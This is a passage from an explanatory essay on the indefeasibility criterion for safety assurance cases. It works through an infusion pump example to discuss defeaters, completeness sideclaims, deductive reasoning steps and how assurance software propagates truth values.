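In the next version of the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". There may always be such doubts, so this remark would make the criterion impossible to meet. In the same passage they concede that we cannot be certain of our beliefs, so they can hardly have meant that the mere possibility of an unknown doubt is enough to make a case fail.

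The remark is also too strict because it covers every unknown doubt, including those that would make no difference. Just before it, Bloomfield and Rushby required only that no credible doubt remain that would change the conclusion. The 2024 paper makes a milder form of the same mistake. After defining indefeasibility in terms of the decision, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that we need not eliminate all doubts, but must have identified them and be confident that they will not change the decision. If we overlooked a doubt about the colour of the pump's casing, the argument could still meet the definition, but it would not meet the explanation's requirement that we identify all doubts.

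On a more charitable reading, an argument loses indefeasibility when there is some particular reason to suspect a gap, such as nobody on the pump team having spoken to a ward nurse. This reading also fits a later example in the manifesto, where an analyst calculates a system's reliability from probabilities supplied by experts. The analyst lists two sources of doubt about the experts' figures, whether they are valid and whether they are repeatable, and the argument needs a sideclaim that there are no others. Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure of this, so they add a third entry, "other doubts", to mark the gap. Their worry is about a particular list, which they have reason to think is too short.

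Even on the charitable reading, a reviewer has to keep "the pump has a serious hazard that nobody has thought of" out of *D*. Anyone who came to believe this would withhold the pump, and the same doubt can be raised about any system, so if *D* includes it, every system fails. If the reviewer excludes it as not credible, she has already decided that the search was complete, before applying the test that was supposed to help her decide. It seems cleaner to let *D* contain only specific doubts, and to treat this blanket doubt as part of the question of how confident people have to be that the equation holds.

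### Stable under what information?

Philosophers and logicians have studied stable belief, mostly without assurance in mind. They always define stability relative to a set of things a person might learn, so a belief can stop being stable when that set grows.

The largest natural set is the set of all truths. Robert Stalnaker modelled this version in a 2006 paper on the logics of knowledge and belief. Suppose a reviewer ranks all the ways the world might be by how plausible she finds them, and believes whatever holds in all of the most plausible ones. When she learns something, she discards the possibilities that conflict with it and believes whatever holds in all of the most plausible ones left. In this model, her belief survives every truth exactly when it holds in every possibility she ranks at least as plausible as the actual world. If it failed in one of those, she would give it up on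 learning the true statement "things are either like that or as they actually are". She can inspect her own ranking, but to know whether her belief would survive every truth, she would also have to know where the actual world falls in it.

In a 2004 paper, Hans Rott found versions of the same stability condition in Plato, Descartes, Klein and Lehrer. He also warned that rankings of possibilities can play very different roles, which are easy to confuse. One ranking may record how plausible the possibilities seem to a person, and another how close they are to the way things are. The word "credible" is open to this confusion. A team that has only visited new hospitals may find a ward with faulty wiring far-fetched, even if such wards are common where the pump will run.

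Brian Skyrms used a smaller set, and made it explicit. In 1977 he proposed a measure of how resilient a probability is. Take a list of statements, and find how far the probability of a claim could move if you learned any of them, or any logical combination of them that leaves the claim open. The resilience is one minus the largest movement. (Without the proviso about leaving the claim open, the claim and its denial could go on the list, and they would move any probability to one or zero.)

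Suppose a reviewer gives the pump a 95% chance of being safe, and her list has one entry, "the ward has old wiring". If learning that this is true would lower her figure to 90%, and learning that it is false would raise it to 96%, the largest movement is 0.05 and the resilience is 0.95. She then adds "nurses hang the pump well above the patient", which would lower her figure to 55% if she learned it was true. The largest movement is now at least 0.40, so the resilience is at most 0.60, even though her evidence and her estimate that the pump is safe have not changed.

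In the 2010s Hannes Leitgeb connected this idea with all-or-nothing belief. On his stability theory, roughly, it is rational to believe a claim if its probability would stay above some threshold, at least one half, no matter what one learned, provided it was compatible with one's beliefs. This is a good account of treating a question as settled, but as a stopping rule it would be too easy for a confident team to satisfy. If the team believes its completeness sideclaim, "there is a further hazard" is incompatible with its beliefs, so the test excludes it.

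Leitgeb also accepts that what a person may rationally believe can depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose a reviewer gives the pump a 90% chance of being safe and distinguishes only two possibilities, safe and unsafe. Nothing compatible with its being safe can shake her belief. She then remembers that the hospital might install the pump on any of twelve wards, all equally likely. An unsafe pump would log a certain error code on any ward. A safe pump would log it only on ward 7, where an X-ray machine triggers it harmlessly. She gives a safe pump on ward 7 a probability of 7.5% and an unsafe pump 10%. If she learned only that the code had appeared, her probability that the pump is safe should drop to 7.5 out of 17.5, or about 43%. Thinking about the wards has made her belief unstable, though she has learned nothing against the pump.

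### What a reviewer has to write down

The word "indefeasible" is therefore incomplete until somebody has said what information the case is supposed to withstand. Before applying the criterion, a reviewer needs to record:

- **The starting point.** Which version of the system and the case she is judging, and on what date. An unconsidered doubt is one that was missing from the record on that date.
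- **The doubts that count.** What they may be about, how likely a doubt must be to be true, how rare an event it may concern given the harm, who judges this, and whether combinations count.
- **The decision.** What the options are, including the alternatives to the system, and how large a change makes it a different decision.
- **The confidence required.** Who has to be confident that no such doubt would change the decision, how confident, and on what grounds.

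For the pump, she might write that she is judging the case as it stood on 1 March. Her options are general use on adult wards, use with restrictions, and no use, in which case the hospital keeps its present pump. A doubt counts if a ward nurse, a pharmacist and a biomedical engineer who did not work on the case would give it at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of being true. If the doubt concerns an event that could kill a patient, the event counts even if it would happen only once in the working life of all pumps of this model. Pairs of doubts count too. She must be 95% confident that no such doubt would change her choice of option, and she must list her reasons.

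Anyone who thinks these figures are too lax or too strict can now say which ones they would change. If a pharmacist points out in April that a certain drug forms crystals in the pump's tubing, the reviewer can check whether her test was meant to cover that doubt.

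## Building an argument that shows where it could be incomplete

To help reviewers find the doubts that count, Rushby proposes building the argument from deductive steps, in which the subclaims and sideclaim, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Anyone who doubts the conclusion then has to doubt a particular premise, so reviewers have fewer places to look.

Most people instead write assurance cases with inductive steps, in which the subclaims support a claim but do not guarantee it. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on using language models to find defeaters, describes this as the typical approach.

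### Why "strongly suggests" is not enough

Suppose the pump team had left out its completeness sideclaim and argued only that controlling the original three hazards strongly suggests that the pump is safe. All three subclaims could be true of a pump that kills a patient because its line blocks. Whenever subclaims only suggest a claim, they could all be true while the claim is false, and a description of how that could happen is a defeater. Rushby therefore thinks the indefeasibility criterion requires deductive steps. He regards an inductive step as an admitted gap where a defeater can exist. Bloomfield and Rushby say such a step is either fallacious or missing some subclaims.

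A deductive step leaves no such gap. If the pump is unsafe, at least one premise is false, and the reviewer can check the premises one at a time. The blocked line, for example, makes the completeness sideclaim false.

The conclusion of a deductive step is still only as good as its premises. "All blue pumps are safe, and this pump is blue, so it is safe" is a valid deduction, but it gives no reason to believe that all blue pumps are safe. Rushby therefore treats two kinds of step differently. Evidential steps go from evidence to a claim, such as from flow measurements to "the pump delivers the dose it is set to deliver". No set of measurements can guarantee that, so people weigh the evidence and accept the claim once its weight crosses a threshold. Reasoning steps go from claims to a further claim and must be deductive.

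This approach is a form of natural language deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an attempt at a valid proof from premises that are plausible but not certain. The conclusion is therefore also plausible but not certain. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism because she thought the approach misrepresented how people argue. Rushby replies that he is not describing arguments in general. Engineers construct assurance cases deliberately, so they can choose to construct them this way.

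*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the same name for a looser standard, which allows inductive steps if each crosses a preset threshold of probability or credibility. Under that standard, the pump team could keep "strongly suggests" and give the step a high rating. But a rating doesn't show what might be missing, so a reviewer who disagreed with it would have nothing specific to investigate.

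### Parts that a team can list

Many reasoning steps divide a system into parts. In Rushby's example, a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2. In the pump, these could be the parts that detect a bubble, decide what to do and stop the motor. The total is at most 9 milliseconds, so the system seems to meet the requirement.

The subsystem limits alone don't make the step deductive, because signals also take time to pass between the subsystems. If the signals take 2 milliseconds in all, the pump can need 11 milliseconds even though every subsystem keeps within its limit. The team has to add the assumption that the signals take no more than 1 millisecond in all and that nothing else causes a delay. The total is then at most 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10 milliseconds, and the step is deductive. The team can support the assumption fairly easily, since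 it has the circuit diagram and can measure the delays.

Listing all the parts is not always enough, because some properties do not carry over from the parts to the whole. Rushby points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and other parts are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. A pump's battery and alarm might each work properly, and the pump could still be dangerous because the alarm drains the battery. So the team also has to state why the property carries over.

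### Hazards, which nobody can list for certain

The pump has no diagram of its hazards. For cases like this, Rushby recommends a different construction, which the pump team could follow like this:

1. Start from a general principle, that a system is safe if its makers have eliminated or adequately controlled all its hazards.
2. Carry out a hazard analysis. With the blocked lines, contamination and electrical faults from the FDA's tables, the team now has six hazards.
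3. Write a subclaim for each hazard, saying that the design controls it.
4. Add the completeness sideclaim that these six are all the hazards the pump has, and that the subclaims deal with them in combination as well as singly.
5. Support the sideclaim with evidence about the hazard analysis, such as which method the team used, how diligently it worked and how well the method has performed in the past.

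If the sideclaim and the six subclaims are true, the general principle guarantees that the pump is safe. Anyone who suspects a seventh hazard now has to dispute the sideclaim, and therefore the evidence for it.

This gives the reviewer more specific questions to ask. When the argument only "strongly suggested" safety, she and the team could argue about how strong the step seemed. Now she can ask whether a ward nurse took part in the analysis, or how many hazards were found only after release in earlier pumps that the team had analysed the same way.

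But rewriting the argument has not made a seventh hazard any less likely. If a certain drug forms crystals in the tubing, the sideclaim is false until somebody notices, though the evidence for it may look excellent. The doubt is as large as before, but it now concerns the evidence for the sideclaim instead of the reasoning step.

Rushby acknowledges this transfer and insists that it is "not a trick". He argues that when people allow inductive steps, nobody has to justify how close a step comes to a guarantee, whereas a team that writes down a completeness sideclaim has to defend it. That seems a real gain, though it doesn't settle whether the evidence can ever be strong enough.

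It could still become a trick if the team stopped at the fourth stage. Any step becomes deductive if someone adds the sideclaim "nothing else makes the pump unsafe". Bloomfield and Rushby also allow a team to leave a sideclaim as an explicit assumption without evidence, and the argument would still pass a check of its logic. They find unsupported sideclaims useful early in development, when a team can attach one that reads ["something missing here"]. The step then counts as deductive for the time being, and the sideclaim marks it as unfinished. In a final assurance case, a reviewer should look first at what supports the completeness sideclaim.

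Completeness sideclaims also appear lower in the argument. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, the claim that a testing process is sound rests on three subclaims: that the test oracle (the means of judging whether a result is correct) is sound, that the procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the actual software. The step also needs a sideclaim that nothing else threatens the tests, supported by evidence much like a hazard analysis. They recommend that specialists develop a theory of sound testing separately, so that many cases can reuse it. Reuse should work better for tests than for hazards, because a flow test can go wrong in much the same ways from pump to pump, while a new pump may have a new hazard.

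### Too little evidence and worthless evidence

Moving doubts into the evidence helps only if people can manage them there. Rushby requires a team to eliminate noetic defeat, in which the evidence is left with no basis. The team only has to manage graduated defeat, because there could always be more evidence.

A measure of the weight of evidence that Rushby recommends, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, helps to show the difference. For evidence *E* and a claim *C*, it is:

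> (P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)) / (P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)).

Here P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The measure is close to 1 when the evidence would be very surprising unless the claim were true, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way.

Suppose an accurate pump would pass every flow test, while an inaccurate one would have an independent 1% chance of failing each test. If the pump passes every test, the measure is about 0.46 after 100 tests, 0.96 after 400 and 0.99 after 500. Running more tests would therefore answer the graduated objection that 400 were too few.

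Suppose the flow meter is stuck and displays the rate the pump is set to, whatever the pump delivers. Accurate and inaccurate pumps would both pass every test, so the measure is 0 after 400 tests and would still be 0 after four million. The stuck meter is a faulty test oracle, which is one of Rushby's examples of noetic defeat. Another is testing one version of the software and shipping a different one.

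The team can manage a graduated defeater by running more tests or adding evidence that is strong where testing is weak. For example, static analysis, which examines a program without running it, covers every possible run but only a few properties. More of the same evidence doesn't help against a noetic defeater, so the team has to check the meter or the software version, or restrict its claim. If it tested only thin fluids, for instance, it could claim accuracy only for thin fluids.

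The two are less distinct than this suggests. Rushby writes that tests have no value if the oracle "could be" faulty, but any flow meter could be faulty. The team can at most produce something like a calibration certificate, which is itself imperfect evidence. In practice, eliminating a noetic defeater therefore means making it unlikely enough to pass a threshold.

Both kinds of doubt also apply to the completeness sideclaim. "The hazard analysis should have taken another month" is graduated. "Nobody who took part had ever used a pump on a ward" is closer to noetic, because another month with the same people might not help.

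### Hempel's provisos

Another objection to deductive steps, from the philosophy of science, is that if even physics cannot provide them, it seems unreasonable to expect a pump manufacturer to do so.

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, describes breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the halves close together on long threads at the same height. According to the theory of magnetism, they should settle into a straight line. But they won't if there is a strong draught or another strong magnetic field nearby, and the theory rules out neither. The prediction depends on what Hempel calls a proviso, an assumption that is essential but usually unstated. Similarly, astronomers who use Newton's theory to predict how the planets will move have to assume that no force acts on them except their gravitational attraction to each other and the sun.

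Hempel defines a proviso as a claim that, in a particular application of a theory, only the factors already taken into account make a difference. The pump team's completeness sideclaim has the same form, but it is about hazards rather than forces.

Hempel argues that predicting only that the halves will *probably* line up does not avoid provisos, because the theory of magnetism does not cover how often draughts occur and so cannot provide that probability. The same objection applies to inductive steps in assurance. A team that weakens "the pump is safe" to "the pump is very probably safe" needs some idea of how often pumps have unlisted hazards, and studying the six listed ones will not provide it. The inductive step depends on the completeness of the list just as much as the deductive one does, but the team has not written this down.

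Rushby treats provisos the same way as hazards. The team states its assumptions, claims that they are sufficient and gives evidence for that claim. He says that people using an inductive step claim that something holds under certain provisos but that there may be others, while people using a deductive step name their assumptions and add "this is where we make our stand". He admits that nobody can be sure they have identified every proviso. So although he calls the problem solved, he has mostly shown how to state it so that others can challenge it.

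Committing to a specific claim makes it easier to learn from failure. Hempel notes that provisos normally prevent observations from refuting a theory, because some disturbance might always be to blame. Similarly, if a pump injures someone, a team that made an inductive case can say that it only claimed strong support. But if the team declared that there are only six hazards and a seventh injures someone, it was wrong about a particular claim, and people can investigate how the hazard analysis missed the seventh hazard.

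The sideclaim also has to be definite, specifying which injuries, patients and conditions of use it covers. The philosophers Earman and Roberts quote a dilemma that Marc Lange attributes to Hempel: many supposed laws are either false, because the stated relation does not always hold, or shorthand for claims that state no relation. "The halves line up unless something stops them" is hardly a prediction, and "The pump is safe unless something else is wrong with it" is just as empty. Earman and Roberts think that, once the confusions are cleared away, the remaining problem is scientific and not philosophical. That suits Rushby's approach, since whether a seventh hazard exists is then a question for engineers and nurses.

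### The view that assurance arguments cannot be deductive

Rushby emphatically rejects the view that complexity and uncertainty prevent assurance arguments from being deductive. He attributes this view to the computer scientist Marsha Chechik and her colleagues, writing in 2019, and to Valentín Cassano, Tom Maibaum and S. Grigorova.

In the abstract of her talk *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, Chechik argues that much software for open-world tasks, such as perceiving the road in a self-driving car, has no complete specification, or none that is practical to write. Without a specification, the software cannot be verified deductively. People have to generalize from tests instead, so practical assurance is "more inductive than deductive".

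Rushby accepts much of this. In slides from a talk in January of that year, Rushby (2017) wrote that an assurance case "cannot expect to prove its claim" and that the overall argument is therefore inductive. In his later scheme, generalizing from tests belongs to the evidential steps, which do not have to be deductive. The dispute is about the reasoning steps, where Chechik and her colleagues are closer to his view than his rejection suggests. In their example of a car's lane-management system, they add a claim that two listed hazards are the only ones that could make the system unsafe. If that is true and the design controls both, the system is safe. This claim is a completeness sideclaim, although they don't call it that, and like Rushby, they say that it moves the uncertainty into the evidence.

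They also criticize a weaker version of the same argument, which supports completeness by citing a lack of contrary evidence without describing any search for it. The same criticism would apply to the pump team if its only evidence were that it knew of no other hazards.

Chechik's point about specifications still applies, because a team that cannot say what correct behaviour would be will struggle to write subclaims that guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by asking for steps that are as deductive as possible and for special attention to any gap that remains.

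Cassano and Maibaum object to deduction itself. In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, they ask when a safety argument is properly formulated, using as their example the step from "all identified hazards have been mitigated" to "the system is safe". In *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded*, they and Grigorova want safety arguments to have rules as exact as those of mathematical logic, but they deny that classical logic can supply them. In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion, but safety engineers often have to withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new.

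They propose attaching exceptions to the inferences themselves. For example, a train that is ready to leave will eventually depart after the signal turns green, unless the driver cannot see the signal. They accept the argument as long as nobody has derived the exception, though they recommend arguing separately that the driver can see the signal. Rushby would make "the driver can see the signal" a premise, so nobody could draw the conclusion without supporting that premise. His format seems better for deciding when to stop, because a team should not benefit from failing to look for exceptions. It also allows conclusions to be withdrawn, since a conclusion loses its support when one of its premises does. Both formats still depend on somebody thinking of the exception.

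Cassano and colleagues make the stronger objection that no clear boundary separates reasoning about evidence from the rest of the argument. If they are right, Rushby is wrong to say that he confines all the uncertainty to the evidential steps. The timing example supports them. The step looks like a complete deduction, because 3 + 4 + 2 is less than 10, until someone thinks of the signal delays. Formal modelling, which Rushby suggests for complicated steps, would expose the omission only if the model included the links between subsystems. For most steps, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on people to judge whether the written justification is good enough, and their software treats the justification as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater. A missing assumption can therefore go unnoticed in a step that everyone believes is deductive.

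Reviewers can look for such assumptions by challenging each step. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this as a systematic way to search for defeaters. For the pump, a reviewer would try to describe a device for which every subclaim and sideclaim in the step is true but the claim above them is false. If she succeeds, the team has to add or strengthen a sideclaim and find evidence for it.

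## Recording and resolving doubts until none is open

When a reviewer finds a way for the pump to be unsafe that the argument doesn't cover, somebody has to record the doubt and resolve it. Tracking these doubts is the part of applying the indefeasibility criterion that software can do. Clarissa/ASCE, the program that supports Assurance 2.0, is designed to mark every claim true, false or unsupported and to work out from these values whether the top claim still stands.

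### From a vague doubt to a settled one

Suppose the reviewer notices that none of the six hazards on the pump team's list concerns the keypad. She adds a note, "I think there is something missing here", and attaches it to the completeness sideclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow notes as vague as this. In their scheme, a doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet, and people can attach one to any part of the argument, including another defeater.

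She then makes it more specific: "The pump has a hazard that is not on the list, because a bouncing key can enter a digit twice." Key bounce occurs in real pumps. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a user who programs 10 mL per hour while the pump registers 100. *Human Error?* reproduces a notice from the manufacturer Cardinal Health warning that a bounce could turn 4.8 mL per hour into 44.8 on its Alaris SE pumps.

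The harm is an over-infusion, which is already on the list, but the team looked only for ways the pump could run faster than its setting. A key bounce makes the setting itself wrong. The pump still runs at exactly that setting, so it would pass all four hundred flow tests.

The team investigates the defeater by building a small argument under it, called a subcase, about whether the defeater is true. If the keypad already filters out repeated signals, the team can refute the defeater and the original argument stands. The team can keep the refuted defeater in the file as commentary, since a later reviewer may well have the same worry.

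If a technician presses each key a thousand times and some presses produce two digits, the evidence sustains the defeater. The team then has to change the argument, and probably the pump. A team can instead accept a defeater as a residual doubt when the risk is small enough, but the risk of a tenfold overdose is too large.

The investigation might also be inconclusive. For example, a new keypad might never bounce in the test, but nobody knows what a worn one does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the challenged claim then stays unsupported, so an inconclusive investigation doesn't allow a team to close its argument. The paper also suggests choosing which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve.

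### How the values are worked out

The program starts with the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument and works upwards. The main rules are:

| Part of the argument | Its value |
|---|---|
| An assumption | true |
| A claim with nothing underneath it | unsupported |
| A claim about what somebody measured | true if the evidence is there, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the measurement means | true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
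| A claim above a reasoning step | true if all the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an ordinary defeater attached | unsupported, unless the defeater is false, in which case it has no effect |
| A claim with an exact defeater attached | the opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| A defeater accepted as a residual doubt | false |

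(A claim about what a measurement means also needs the claim about the measurement, and any sideclaim, to be true.)

An exact defeater's claim directly negates the claim it points at. The program does not interpret the wording of claims, so a person has to mark a defeater as exact. An ordinary defeater cannot make a claim false, because it may only remove the reason for believing the claim.

False values do not pass up through a reasoning step either. The pump team's step has the form "if the list is complete and the design controls every hazard on it, then the pump is safe". If the list turns out to be incomplete, concluding that the pump is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". The design might control the missing hazard anyway, for instance because the keypad's supplier built in a filter that nobody on the team knew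 about. So the claim above the step, that the pump is safe, becomes unsupported rather than false.

Bloomfield and colleagues note an exception, where the subclaims are equivalent to the claim above them, given the sideclaim. The pump example nearly fits this exception. If the list is complete and the design does not control air in the line, the pump is unsafe. But a program that does not interpret the claims can't recognise this, so it still marks the top claim unsupported. A reviewer who sees "unsupported" therefore has to check the lower claims to find out whether the team is missing a document or the pump is dangerous.

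The rules also carry doubt only upward. If someone challenges the team's definition of "safe" in the top claim, the six subclaims beneath it keep the value true, even though they may all be based on the wrong definition. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think no calculation could determine which parts of a challenged argument need to change.

### The bouncing key

Here are the values at each stage of the reviewer's objection:

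| Claim | Before the objection | Doubt raised | Doubt sustained | Pump and argument changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six original subclaims | true | true | true | true |
| New subclaim: the design controls wrong rates entered at the keypad | absent | absent | absent | true |
| Completeness sideclaim | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| Defeater: a bouncing key is an unlisted hazard | absent | unsupported | true | false |
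| Top claim: the pump is safe | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |

As soon as the reviewer attaches her defeater, the sideclaim becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, even if she offers no evidence. The six subclaims are unaffected, because her objection is about what the list leaves out.

The team then builds the subcase, which has three subclaims: one press of a key can register as two digits, the resulting rate can harm a patient, and nothing on the list covers this. All three are true, so the defeater, previously unsupported, is true as well. The sideclaim and the top claim have the same value as before, but for a different reason, and the team now has to fix the problem instead of finishing its investigation of the defeater.

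Engineers change the keypad's software so that it ignores a second signal from the same key within fifty milliseconds. The technician repeats the thousand presses, and no press registers twice. The team adds wrong keypad entries to its list as a seventh hazard, adds a subclaim with the new test results as evidence, and rewrites the sideclaim to cover all seven.

The reviewer's defeater is still attached to the sideclaim. The team can most simply mark it "addressed", which makes the program treat it as a comment, and add a note saying what was wrong and how they fixed it. Alternatively, the team can attach an exact defeater to the reviewer's defeater, claiming that a bouncing key is no longer an unlisted hazard. If the new tests and list support that claim, the reviewer's defeater becomes false.

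Refuting one premise of the reviewer's subcase is not enough to unblock the sideclaim. The new tests show that "one press can register as two digits" is no longer true, but false values don't pass up through a reasoning step, so the defeater above would become unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the sideclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe attacking part of a defeater's subcase as a way to refute the defeater, but by their own rules somebody must also show that the defeater itself is false or mark it as addressed. When they published their report in May 2024, the program did not yet support reasoning with false values.

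The repaired argument has a weakness that the values do not show. The evidence for the new sideclaim is largely the same hazard analysis that missed key bounce, a problem the FDA describes on a public web page. The rules let the team add one item to the list and continue, but a reviewer should also ask why the analysis missed the hazard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether resolving a defeater should restore the earlier confidence in a case or increase it. When a defeater turns out to be true, confidence in the search should arguably fall, even after the repair.

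### A different rule for uncertain sideclaims

In Assurance 2.0, a failed subclaim and a failed sideclaim have the same effect on the claim above them. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, argue for treating the two failures differently. They add a third truth value, "uncertain". If the sideclaim is true, the conclusion takes the combined value of the subclaims, which can be false. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain whatever the subclaims are.

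Their example is the claim that a machine-learning tool finds cracks from photographs as well as an expert does by inspecting the structure in person. Tests show that the tool does as well as experts looking at the same photographs. That supports the claim only if experts do as well from photographs as they do in person, and they may not. The conclusion is therefore uncertain, however good the test results are. It would also be uncertain if the tool had done badly, because an unsuitable comparison is weak evidence either way.

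Both schemes treat the bouncing key in much the same way, since a doubtful sideclaim leaves the pump's safety uncertain or unsupported. They differ when the list is complete but the design fails to control air in the line. Under the DNV rule, the claim "the pump is safe" is then false, which is a more useful result than "unsupported".

But the DNV rule gives the wrong answer when a conclusion could be true without all its subclaims. In the timing example, the pump has 10 milliseconds in all, with limits of 3, 4 and 2 for the subsystems and 1 for the signals. If detecting the bubble takes 3.5 milliseconds, the first subclaim is false. But if deciding what to do takes only 3, the total is still at most 3.5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9.5, and the pump meets its requirement. Under the DNV rule, we would conclude that it doesn't, unless the sideclaim also had to establish that each limit was necessary.

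Oddly, finding a second problem can also improve the status of a top claim that is already false. Suppose everyone agrees that the pump lets air into the line, so the top claim is false. If a reviewer then discovers that the list of hazards is incomplete, the sideclaim is no longer true and the top claim moves from false to uncertain, although the second problem can hardly have made the pump safer.

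Hafver and colleagues set a stricter standard than Bloomfield and colleagues for claims that rest directly on evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a claim about a measurement is true as long as the evidence is present, and people judge the quality of that evidence higher in the argument. For Hafver and colleagues, evidence can establish a claim as true or false only if it points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source and method are trustworthy, and somebody has looked for evidence against the claim. They have not yet tested their approach on real cases.

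### Doubts that the team accepts

Some doubts cannot be eliminated. A pump might be designed to survive one sensor failing, and past experience might suggest that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail together. The team can accept this as a residual doubt. The program then gives it the value false, as if somebody had refuted it, so an argument can be closed while it still contains doubts that everyone agrees are real.

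This would be an easy way to close any argument if teams could accept whatever they liked. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a team to show that the chance of having wrongly accepted a doubt, combined with the worst that could follow, is below a threshold. They use four levels of severity:

- Significant: a single doubt is above the threshold, so the team must eliminate or mitigate it.
- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
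- Manageable: a group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in both number and combined severity.
- Negligible: even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold.

Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain at the final assessment. Key bounce would be a significant doubt, so it could not remain. Warnings from an automated code checker that a person has reviewed by hand might each leave a minor doubt, since the reviewer could have made a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such warnings might be acceptable but not a hundred.

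People assign these levels and decide when to mark a defeater as addressed. Either decision can close an open argument, so a reviewer needs to see the reasons. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how serious the defeater would be. Suppose the pump team dismisses a doubt about worn keys because hospitals replace the keypad every two years. If the team records that reason, a hospital that never replaces keypads can see that the doubt still applies to it.

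### What the software cannot check

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) extend the automatic check in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. They translate an assurance case into a logic program and query whether the top claim follows. If it does, the program outputs a justification. If it doesn't, running the opposite query returns the unresolved defeaters. One of the assurance cases they test is for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot.

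They call the property they are checking "indefeasibly justified", and part of their definition is that no *unresolved* defeater could change the decision. But the indefeasibility criterion also covers *overlooked* defeaters, and the query can't return a defeater that nobody has entered. Their separate check for completeness has the same limit. It finds items on a predefined list that lack some required property, so it could show that one of the pump's six hazards had no subclaim, but not that a seventh hazard was missing from the list.

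In one of their examples, a father is reading an assurance case arguing that a student called Tim is a safe driver, and nothing in it concerns the condition of Tim's car. A person might well notice the omission, but the program would report it only if somebody had already written a rule that the case must cover the car. Murugesan and colleagues are exploring ways to identify defeaters automatically, but the indefeasibility check they describe works on the defeaters already in the case.

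The program assessed the pump's top claim as true before the reviewer objected and again after the repair. In the first version, a nurse could have typed 10 and given a patient 100. The program did not mark that argument as open because nobody had yet attached a defeater.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to separate work. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) write that this search still lacks structure, and they sort defeaters into seven broad categories as a basis for a more standard approach. A team could consider how each category might apply to its pump, but it could also close its argument without doing so.

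## Asking whether an overlooked doubt would change the decision

The indefeasibility criterion covers doubts that nobody has recorded. A reviewer cannot check these one at a time, but she may still be able to find out whether they matter. Sometimes one argument deals with a whole class of doubts, including those nobody has thought of. Otherwise, she can estimate how likely an overlooked flaw is and whether that is likely enough to change the decision.

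### Making a class of doubts irrelevant

Suppose the pump team adds a mechanical limiter, a valve that lets no more than 50 mL per hour into the patient however fast the motor runs. Suppose also that the ward uses the pump only for drugs that are harmless at that rate. Then no software fault can cause a harmful over-infusion, and the reviewer doesn't need a list of software faults to know this. A bouncing key, a rounding error or a fault nobody has found yet could make the motor run too fast, but the limiter would still cap the flow. By establishing a few facts about the valve, the reviewer can show that no doubt about the software would change the decision about this hazard.

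Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar option for components built before anyone wrote an assurance case for them. The team can look for reasons why the component is safe, or put it inside an architecture where it needs little or no trust. They warn that finding reasons may be infeasible for components that use machine learning, because these lack a design that could supply them. They also mention "monitored architectures", in which a highly trustworthy monitor checks a less trusted main system.

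The limiter only prevents rates above 50 mL per hour. It doesn't help a patient whose pump stops or whose line has air in it. It also lets through any wrong rate below 50, so a patient who should get 5 mL per hour could get almost ten times that. If a doctor prescribes a stronger drug, the argument fails even if the valve works perfectly.

Doubts about the limiter itself also remain. It could stick open, or a technician could fit one with the wrong rating. But a valve with one moving part is much easier to examine thoroughly than the pump's software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, make the related point that developers might achieve fault-free software in inherently simple products.

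The limiter also has to be independent of the software. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software has an over-infusion fault and a 1% chance that the limiter is defective. If the two problems are independent, the chance of both is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the same mistake would cause both, such as a wrong figure for the highest safe rate, the chance could be as high as 1%.

A looser argument of this kind applies to control systems in general, and Bloomfield and Rushby use it to help explain why aircraft are safer than calculations of confidence suggest. A control system reads its sensors and adjusts its outputs many times a second, so a fault that rarely has an effect will spoil only a few adjustments before later ones correct the error. Backup components that vote on the right answer also hide many small defects. These features make harm from small faults less likely but don't rule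 it out. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 that pitched out of control in flight as a case where a small defect had major consequences.

### Calculating how complete the list must be

No limiter will protect a patient from every hazard missing from the pump team's list. For those, the reviewer can try putting numbers on the argument. The team's original version, with three subclaims and the completeness sideclaim, keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose she is 99% confident in each subclaim and 95% confident in the sideclaim. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to combine these figures:

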